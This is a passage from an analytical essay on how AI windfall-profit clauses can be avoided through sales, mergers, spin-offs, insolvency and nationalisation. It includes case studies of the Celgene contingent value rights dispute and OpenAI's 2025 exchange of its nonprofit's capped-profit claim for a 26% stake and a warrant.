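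A developer could also sell its technology to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this would not pay, because the sale price counts as profit and the clause takes its part of that too. In their example, the clause would take two-thirds of the technology's value and leave stockholders a third. The stockholders would still lose by selling for less than the full value. At full value or more, the distributor would receive at least as much as if the developer had kept the technology.

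Under the 2020 brackets, the argument is even stronger for technology that is already succeeding. Say GWP is $120 trillion and the technology will certainly earn $2 trillion a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, a developer that kept it would owe about $1.7 trillion over the decade. If the developer instead sold it for $20 trillion, much of its profit in the year of the sale would fall in the 50% bracket, and it would owe about $6.2 trillion.

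### Selling it before anyone knows

The argument fails for technology that has a small chance of success. Suppose the technology has a 1% chance of earning $10 trillion in one year and will otherwise earn nothing. A fair price, ignoring interest and risk, would be $100 billion. If gross world product is $120 trillion, the clause exempts the first $120 billion of profit, so a developer with no other profits would owe nothing on the sale.

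If the developer kept the technology and it succeeded, it would owe about $1.77 trillion. The expected payment is 1% of that, or $17.7 billion, which leaves the stockholders with an expected $82.3 billion. Buyer and seller both gain from any price between $82.3 billion and $100 billion. At $91 billion, they gain roughly $9 billion each, and the distributor loses its claim. A developer whose other profits already exceeded $120 billion would owe 1% of the price, which is still less than a tenth of the $17.7 billion expected payment.

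The saving comes from rates that rise with profits. A clause that took 17.7% of all profits would collect $17.7 billion on average whether or not the developer sold. But it would also take 17.7% of ordinary profits, and few companies would sign it.

Bridge warns of a version in which the seller knows more than everyone else. A large stockholder privately believes that one business unit has an 80% chance of triggering the clause. The stockholder gets the developer to exchange the unit for stock in a company not bound by the clause and pass that stock to the developer's stockholders. The stockholders would keep an interest in the windfall and owe the distributor nothing. To reverse the deal, the distributor would have to prove what the unit was worth, what the developer knew and that the buyer had acted in bad faith. A distributor that already owned stock in the developer would be much safer,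 because it would receive its share of the new stock along with the other stockholders.

### Protections against an early sale

*England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests that the developer's duty of good faith could include telling the distributor about any planned sale or licence of AI technology. But an English court might decide that a developer acts in good faith when it openly makes a sale that benefits its stockholders.

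A right to refuse consent is stronger, but a buyer who didn't know about the contract can usually keep what it bought, so the developer should publish the clause. The right should also cover exclusive licences and the hiring of whole teams. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection without buying the company, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence.

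The distributor could agree to consent to any sale in which the buyer signs the clause. Lawyers call this a successor clause. In the example above, a buyer that expected to owe $17.7 billion would pay that much less for the technology, so a sale would no longer save anything. A buyer with large profits of its own would object, because the brackets would apply to those too. The parties could limit the clause to profits from the purchased technology, but would then have to argue about which profits those were.

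Another solution is to charge a percentage of the sale price. O'Keefe and colleagues mention American local governments that help pay for sports arenas in return for part of the gain if the owner later sells the team for a windfall price. A 10% fee on large sales of AI technology would raise $10 billion in the example. The fee would be easy to calculate, but it would penalise honest sales, and the distributor would still miss most of a real windfall.

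A registered lien continues after a sale unless the distributor releases it. But it secures only what the developer owes, and after an early sale the developer may never owe anything. The contract would therefore have to set a sum that the developer owes if the buyer doesn't sign the windfall clause, and a court might reject a large sum as a penalty.

A developer could also write the distributor's right of approval into its charter, so that its directors had no power to sell without the distributor's consent. Since stockholders can vote to change a charter, the distributor should hold a special share with a veto over such changes. The veto should expressly cover changes made through a merger, because a merger can replace the whole charter. In a 1998 case involving Avatex, Delaware's supreme court let preferred stockholders vote on a merger because their charter protected them from changes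 made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Preferred stockholders whose charter lacked similar words had lost an earlier case.

A veto cannot stop researchers from resigning and rebuilding the technology elsewhere. It would also give the distributor's managers great power over the developer, and a buyer might offer them favours in exchange for approval.

### What a merger does

When two companies merge into one, the surviving company takes on the contracts of both. Buyers usually avoid this by merging a new subsidiary into the target company. The developer would then survive as part of the buyer's group and still be bound by the windfall clause, but the buyer would not be, and it could build the next model in another subsidiary. A successor clause should therefore forbid the developer to merge unless its new parent signs the windfall clause too.

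When a developer is sold, its stockholders receive cash or stock in the buyer. Suppose a distributor owns 5% of Company A, and a buyer pays $130 billion in cash for the whole company. The distributor gets $6.5 billion. If Company A's technology later becomes worth $3 trillion, the 5% stake would have been worth $150 billion.

The distributor could reinvest its $6.5 billion in the buyer. If the buyer were worth $1 trillion after the deal, the distributor would own 0.65% of it, and the windfall would raise its stake's value to about $25 billion. Payment in the buyer's stock would have the same result. Either form of payment may be fair on the day of the merger, but cash ends the distributor's claim unless it reinvests the money in the buyer.

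Under Delaware law, many stockholders who did not vote for a cash merger have appraisal rights, which let them ask a judge for the fair value of their stock instead of the deal price. The judge excludes any gains from the merger itself and often arrives at a figure close to the deal price. Appraisal protects the distributor from an unfair price but doesn't let it keep its stock. A parent that already owns 90% of a company can force out the other holders without a vote.

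Warrants are more fragile than stock. If the distributor can buy 5% of Company A only at a price that values the company at $1 trillion, a cash sale at $130 billion makes the warrant worthless unless its terms cover mergers. Those terms could require the buyer to replace the warrant with one on the buyer's own stock. Many warrants instead pay the holder cash based on a standard pricing formula, but that would also end the claim before the windfall.

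### The Celgene payment that expired

A contingent value right (CVR) is a buyer's promise to pay a company's former stockholders more if a stated event happens after the merger. A distributor could ask for a CVR that required the buyer to make windfall payments. It would need careful drafting, as the most expensive recent CVR dispute shows.

When the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb (BMS) bought Celgene in 2019, it gave Celgene's stockholders one BMS share, $50 in cash and one contingent value right (CVR) for each share they held. Each CVR would pay $9 if the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved three Celgene drugs by set deadlines, according to the Second Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026). If any approval was late, the holders would get nothing and the contract would end. BMS promised to use "Diligent Efforts" to win the approvals.

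BMS met the first deadline but missed the second, because the FDA approved the blood cancer treatment Breyanzi 36 days after the cutoff of 31 December 2020. The third drug met its deadline the following month, but the CVRs had already expired. According to the company's quarterly report, BMS (2026), the CVRs could have paid $6.4 billion, and Breyanzi brought in $896 million in the first half of 2026.

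UMB Bank, the trustee for the CVR holders, sued BMS in June 2021. Dunleavy (2026) writes in *It's BMS vs. Celgene investors once more* that the suit accuses BMS of "slow-playing" the approval to avoid paying. BMS denies this.

Much of the case has been about whether UMB was entitled to bring it. The holders appointed UMB in December 2020 to replace a trustee that one large investor considered too close to BMS. Most of them held their CVRs through brokers, but the contract gave the vote to the registered holder, a company that holds securities for brokers' customers. BMS objected to this nearly two and a half years into the lawsuit, and a judge dismissed the case in September 2024. The appeals court revived it on 13 August 2026, partly because BMS had accepted UMB's appointment when it was made.

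UMB had meanwhile filed a second suit. In December 2025 the judge allowed most of it to proceed, including a claim that BMS acted in bad faith when it removed the CVRs from the stock exchange (Bloomberg Law, *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit*, 2025). In May 2026 the same judge ruled that an individual CVR holder had no right to enforce the contract (Bloomberg Law, *Bristol-Myers Shuts Down Lawsuit Over Celgene Investor Rights*, 2026).

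Nearly six years after the deadline, no court has decided whether BMS tried hard enough to meet it. The newest notice on UMB Bank's *Holders of Contingent Value Rights* page concerns the August ruling, and the page lists no trial or settlement.

A windfall contingent value right (CVR) should have no deadline, because the buyer controls the pace of the work. It should pay gradually under the windfall function instead of all at once, and it should count the profits of the buyer's whole group. It should also name the distributor as the party that can sue and include a simple procedure for replacing the distributor. Even a disputed CVR can have value, as when Sanofi paid $315 million in 2019 to settle a suit over the CVR from its purchase of Genzyme.

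### Spin-offs and new legal forms

In a spin-off, a company puts one of its businesses into a new company and gives the new company's stock to its own stockholders. A distributor that owns stock ends up with stock in both companies, but one that holds a warrant needs a term that gives it a second warrant for the new company's stock.

A spin-off can greatly reduce the payments due under a promise of cash, even if both companies remain bound. With GWP at $120 trillion, one company with profits of $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion. If it split into two companies that each earned $1.2 trillion, neither would reach the 20% bracket, and together they would owe less than $22 billion. The same would happen if a government broke up the developer to increase competition.

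The clause could add the two companies' profits together for, say, 20 years after a split. But they would soon have different owners, and higher profits at one would then increase what the other owes. A flat rate avoids this problem too, as does a revenue share that binds both companies.

A change of legal form is usually less dangerous. Delaware law treats a converted company as the same company, so its debts and contracts continue. But stockholders receive whatever the conversion plan gives them, and a majority vote can be enough to approve the plan. A distributor may agree to exchange one kind of claim for another, as OpenAI's nonprofit did in 2025.

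### Who gets what in an insolvency

An insolvent company cannot pay all its debts. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a lien receive the value of the property that secures their loans. The costs of the case and certain wages and taxes come next, followed by ordinary creditors and finally stockholders.

Suppose an insolvent developer has $60 billion of assets, including $30 billion of data centres that secure $40 billion of bank loans. It also owes suppliers $40 billion and the distributor $10 billion in overdue windfall payments. The banks take the data centres and become ordinary creditors for the remaining $10 billion. Ignoring costs, wages and taxes, the other $30 billion of assets covers half of the $60 billion in ordinary debts, so the distributor receives $5 billion. If it had held stock, it would have received nothing. A distributor still waiting for promised stock would probably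 do no better, because American law generally gives claims for damages over a company's stock the same priority as the stock itself.

A developer is unlikely to go bankrupt while it earns more than a trillion dollars a year. The greater danger is that it runs out of money before it reaches that level. The bankruptcy judge can then estimate the value of the windfall promise, which may be close to zero, and the bankruptcy can cancel whatever remains. The court can also sell the technology at that early stage, free of most claims, and the distributor can't veto the sale. Judges have also refused to let creditors use special stock to block a bankruptcy filing.

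Selling a stake in an AI company early can be costly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022, it owned about 8% of Anthropic. Its administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, a small fraction of what it would fetch now.

### Royalties that survive a bankruptcy

Some oil and gas royalties survive the operator's bankruptcy because the operator doesn't own them. In Texas, an overriding royalty is an interest in the land, so an operator's creditors generally can't take it. Federal bankruptcy law also protects most production payments, which are royalties that end after an agreed amount of oil or money. The treatment of a net profits interest depends on state law and on whether the contract transferred part of the property or only promised a payment. Even when the royalty survives, money the operator collected before the bankruptcy but didn't pass on may be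 an ordinary debt.

Creditors of an insolvent company can dispute whether a deal described as a transfer of property really was one. After ATP Oil & Gas went bankrupt in 2012, investors who had bought royalties from it had to contest the argument that their purchases were really loans. In 2016 a judge let another company, Sabine Oil & Gas, abandon its contracts with pipeline operators because the contracts had not given the operators an interest in the land.

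A royalty on a drug or an AI model has no land to attach to. In 2001 a company that later became part of Sanofi sold the rights to the drug Acthar Gel for $100,000 plus 1% of annual sales above $10 million. The drug's later owner, Mallinckrodt, went bankrupt in 2020, and a federal appeals court held in 2024 that it could keep selling the drug without paying future royalties because Sanofi had only an unsecured contract claim. The court noted that Sanofi could have licensed the drug instead of selling it, or kept a lien. A distributor with a simple promise of 2% of a developer's revenue would be in much the same position as Sanofi.

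Owning half of a patent would be safer, but under American law each co-owner can use the invention without paying the other. The distributor would therefore need a separate contract to share the developer's income, and that contract might not survive the developer's bankruptcy. A licence is better protected, because if a bankrupt developer abandons the agreement, the distributor can generally keep using the technology as it stood when the case began. It has no right to later models.

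### Nationalisation

If a government takes over a developer by buying its stock, the company remains a party to the clause. But the government could cut prices until there were no profits to share, or pass a law cancelling the clause. If the government took only the technology, the developer would keep its debts and receive compensation. A distributor that held stock in the developer would share in that compensation, which would reflect the technology's value when it was taken rather than any later windfall.

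Compensation can also be zero. When Britain nationalised the bank Northern Rock in 2008, the law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support, and the valuer concluded that its stock was worth nothing.

O'Keefe and colleagues think a windfall clause would make nationalisation less likely, since people in other countries would object to losing their share. They also admit that signing might draw a government's attention to the size of the windfall. In one of their historical examples, the mining company Union Minière made so much money from uranium for the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government of the Belgian Congo a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits.

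A government can also cancel the promise without taking over the company. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that British ministers who wanted the money for themselves might press the competition regulator to declare the clause void.

No contract can fully protect the distributor from the government of the country where the developer operates. A foreign distributor that owns stock may be able to take that government to international arbitration under a treaty that protects foreign investors. The former majority owners of Yukos, a Russian oil company, won $50 billion this way in 2014 and are still trying to collect it.

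## How OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged a claim on excess profits for stock

A distributor can also lose its claim by trading it for something else. In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its right to the company's excess profits and took ordinary stock instead. That right had lasted about six and a half years and was the closest any leading developer had come to a windfall clause.

### The capped-profit company

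OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing capacity. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which limited the returns investors and employees could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

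The nonprofit's right to the excess profits was a residual claim that ranked behind even the investors' claims. The nonprofit would have received little if OpenAI were an ordinary success, but almost all of the profits if the success were extraordinary. Unlike a developer under the 2020 brackets, OpenAI's investors would have kept nothing from further gains once they reached their caps. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff.

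The nonprofit also controlled the company. Only directors with no financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

### What is known of the later caps

OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. It declined to disclose Microsoft's cap, according to Fortune (2019). A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was "single digits now". This is consistent with 2023 press reports that Microsoft's profit was limited to about $92 billion on $13 billion invested, or roughly seven times its investment.

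The caps could also go up. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the original cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times within ten years, and OpenAI would have to make much more profit before the nonprofit received any of the excess.

Each new investment also raised the amount investors could collect before the nonprofit received anything. If OpenAI raised $40 billion with a cap of five times the investment, investors could collect another $200 billion first. The nonprofit's old claim therefore carried a risk much like dilution, although it had no percentage that could shrink.

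### The exchange

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to fully separate the nonprofit from the business. The nonprofit would run charitable projects and hold a minority stake, which press reports valued at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, puts that stake at between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which of two valuations is used. In February 2025 Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and its board refused.

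OpenAI changed its plan in May, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it has its headquarters. The nonprofit would keep control, but OpenAI would still remove the profit caps.

The final terms took effect on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The company became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as its stockholders' interests. All owners now hold the same type of stock, with no limit on what they can earn.

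The Foundation also received a warrant that pays only if OpenAI's stock price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Above that level, the payment rises with the price. OpenAI calls the potential payment "significant additional equity" but has not published its size.

### Comparing the two claims

Let *C* be the most that investors and employees could collect under the caps, and *V* the total value of the company. The old claim pays *V* − *C* when *V* is greater than *C*, and nothing otherwise. A fraction *s* of the stock pays *sV*. The two are equal when

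*V* = *C* / (1 − *s*).

If the caps added up to $1 trillion, a 26% holding would be worth the same as the old claim if the company were worth about $1.35 trillion. The stock would be worth more than the claim below that value and less above it.

The result depends heavily on *C*, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If *C* was $300 billion, the two claims were worth the same at a valuation of $405 billion, below OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion at the time. The nonprofit would then have given up a claim worth $200 billion for stock worth $130 billion. The stock was worth more at that valuation only if *C* exceeded $370 billion.

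Even with caps of $1 trillion, the old claim had some value when investors priced the company at $500 billion. It worked like an option to buy the whole company for $1 trillion, which has value as long as the company might someday be worth more than that. If OpenAI had a 4% chance of ending up worth $10 trillion and would otherwise be worth $104 billion, its average value would be about $500 billion. The stock would pay $130 billion on average and the old claim $360 billion. If OpenAI instead had an even chance of being worth $1 trillion or nothing, its average value and the stock's average payment would be the same, but the old claim would never pay anything.

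So the valuation alone doesn't show whether the exchange was fair. That depends on how likely an enormous success was, and OpenAI's own 2019 forecast favours the old claim. Under that claim, if the company created 100 times what it owed investors and staff, the nonprofit would have received 99% of the total.

### What the warrant adds

If we assume for simplicity that OpenAI issues no more stock, the share price would be ten times higher when the company's value *V* reached $5 trillion. Above that value, a warrant on a fraction *w* of the company would pay *w*(*V* − $5 trillion).

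EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's rights to further stock, presumably the warrant, were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. This allows a rough guess at *w*. With a 4% interest rate and annual stock price volatility of 50% to 80%, the standard option-pricing formula implies a warrant on about 7% to 14% of the company. The table uses a *w* of 10% and caps of $1 trillion.

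| Value of OpenAI | Old claim | 26% of the stock | Stock and warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
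| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $6.7 trillion |

A larger warrant on the same terms would not have closed the gap. Even if it covered the other 74% of the company, the Foundation would get 0.26*V* + 0.74(*V* − $5 trillion), which is *V* − $3.7 trillion. The old claim would always pay $2.7 trillion more. The tenfold threshold is too high for the warrant to match the old claim, unless the caps totaled far more than $1 trillion.

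The warrant also depends on the stock price at the end of the 15 years, in 2040. If another company buys OpenAI for cash in 2035, what the Foundation receives will depend on terms OpenAI has not published.

### The case for the exchange

Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old claim, it would have had to wait, perhaps for decades, until investors had collected everything they were due. The nonprofit announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and protecting society against AI's risks.

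So far the Foundation has spent little. EconoTimes reports about $41 million in grants for 2025. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which is less than 1% of its holdings (Not For Private Gain, 2026). Without dividends, the Foundation has to sell stock or borrow to make large grants.

The stronger argument is that OpenAI needed to raise money, because the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps would be worthless if the company ran out of money first. In September 2025 OpenAI said the new structure would let it raise the capital its mission required. SoftBank had made a $22.5 billion investment conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI raised $122 billion five months after the restructuring, but it still needs outside money. In the third quarter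 of 2026 it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

In the table, if OpenAI becomes worth $10 trillion, the old claim pays $9 trillion and the new one pays $3.1 trillion. Considering only that outcome, the exchange was worthwhile if it made the outcome at least 2.9 times as likely. That is possible if OpenAI would otherwise have fallen far behind better-funded rivals. It is less plausible if OpenAI could have raised most of the money with generous caps, as it did with Microsoft's $13 billion.

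### The case against

The nonprofit used to have a right to all profits above the caps, and it now has a right to about a quarter of the company. The exchange reduced what the nonprofit would receive from a true windfall, and the nonprofit gained most in cases where OpenAI is a very successful business but produces no windfall.

Not For Private Gain judged the final terms much better than the December 2024 proposal. It considered them good if the stock and warrant together matched the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up, based on the projections OpenAI had shown its investors, and a loss for the public if they did not. Outsiders can't make that comparison properly without knowing the caps and the size of the warrant.

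It also raised the concern that the warrant would reward haste. The Foundation stands to gain from a risky release that might lift the stock price above the threshold before 2040, and a committee of the Foundation's board decides whether that release is safe. Ordinary stock creates some of the same pressure but has no deadline.

Other critics objected to the nonprofit's dependence on the company. A coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity. Their precedent, according to LAist, was the health insurer Blue Cross of California, which moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations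 contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable purpose.

Very little of the independent valuation work is public. The nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers, and Delaware's attorney general hired another, Moelis & Company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives no figure from Moelis's work. Musk's bid of $97.4 billion came from a rival and covered control of OpenAI as well as the claim on profits, but it does suggest that the $30 billion reported a few weeks earlier was too low.

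At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, two law professors defended the for-profit business. One testified that it had generated about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That is good evidence that the nonprofit gained from having a for-profit business, but it doesn't show that 26% of the stock was worth more than the claim on excess profits it replaced.

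### What the attorneys general required

American states supervise charities, and the two attorneys general used that power to bargain. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of the detail. The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. The company needs the Foundation's approval for any sale of the company or its material assets, any change to the mission, and any new stock that carries votes for directors. The Foundation can also veto changes to its Class N rights, including changes made through a merger, which the veto held by Avatex's preferred stockholders also covered.

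On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can stop a model's release. The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its models, research and staff without charge.

These terms protect the Foundation's control much better than its financial stake. None of California's conditions keeps its 26% share from shrinking when the company sells stock or gives it a larger share in a windfall.

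The nonprofit's control also has limits. Other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. At the trial the following May, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had formally requested delays to two model releases. His testimony is some evidence against Weissman's claim, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee had any staff of its own.

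### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaking a promise to keep it a charity. He asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding the same day. Any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off date for each claim. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists three such dates, between August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he would appeal.

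The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its donors, or whether the nonprofit received a fair price in 2025. By the time OpenAI ended the caps, Musk could no longer sue over the steps that had turned the charity into a business. A distributor could likewise miss the deadline to sue if a developer changes in stages.

### Dilution and a public listing

The March 2026 round sold about 14% of the company, which by itself would have reduced the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 22.3%. Interfax-Ukraine, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI has since raised another $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That would leave the Foundation with about 22%, or slightly less after new stock for employees. At that valuation, its stake is worth about $275 billion, more than twice the original $130 billion.

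If someone bought the company at that price and the caps totaled $1 trillion, the old claim would now be worth $250 billion, about as much as the stock. But OpenAI would have had to offer the new investors caps as well. If the $137 billion raised in 2026 had come with caps of five times the investment, *C* would have risen to nearly $1.7 trillion, and the price would still be below the threshold at which the old claim starts to pay.

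Issuing new stock also raises the valuation the company must reach to meet the warrant's condition, which is a tenfold rise in OpenAI's share price. After the two rounds, that valuation is about $5.9 trillion.

In June 2026 OpenAI took a first step towards a public listing by submitting a confidential filing to the American securities regulator (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September Altman said OpenAI would not list its stock until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models (Mint 2026, *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*). Interfax-Ukraine reports that the listing is expected in 2027.

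A stock market listing would make it much easier for the Foundation to sell stock and fund its work. It would also bring in stockholders who may resent a charity's control. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's powers will survive, and that any stock for the US government will not come from the Foundation's holding.

### Who had to agree

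The nonprofit's board approved the exchange unanimously. All but one of its directors were also to serve on the new company's board, so nearly the same people would be responsible for both sides of the exchange. The 2019 rule kept directors with a financial stake from voting on conflicts, but it did not address directors who owed duties to two organisations. California now requires those directors to take annual training on their duties. It also required that, within a year, one more director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. By September 2026 OpenAI had not named one.

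Investors also had rights to bargain with. Microsoft announced its support for the restructuring as part of a new agreement with OpenAI, and it gained from the end of the caps on investors' returns. Without the recent funding rounds, Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5%.

The beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are all of humanity, had no vote on the exchange. Under Delaware law they are represented by the state's attorney general, who is elected in a state of about a million people. The 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, and she and California's attorney general got that changed. But they only agreed not to object, which is weaker than certifying that the price was right. California's memorandum lists among the grounds for its decision that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, but gives no calculation to support this.

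The protection against a second exchange is even weaker. The Foundation's board can give up its Class N stock. It must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a reduction in its special rights, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But the memorandum doesn't require the state's permission, so an attorney general who objected would probably have to go to court.

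A windfall clause should set stricter rules for such an exchange. Directors of the distributor who have no seat on the developer's board and own none of its stock should decide whether to make the exchange, and a court should have to approve it after hearing from someone appointed to argue against it. The distributor should also publish the terms of both claims and what each would pay at several company values, including values high enough for a true windfall. Two claims with the same average value can pay very different amounts in a windfall, so publishing an average valuation is not enough.
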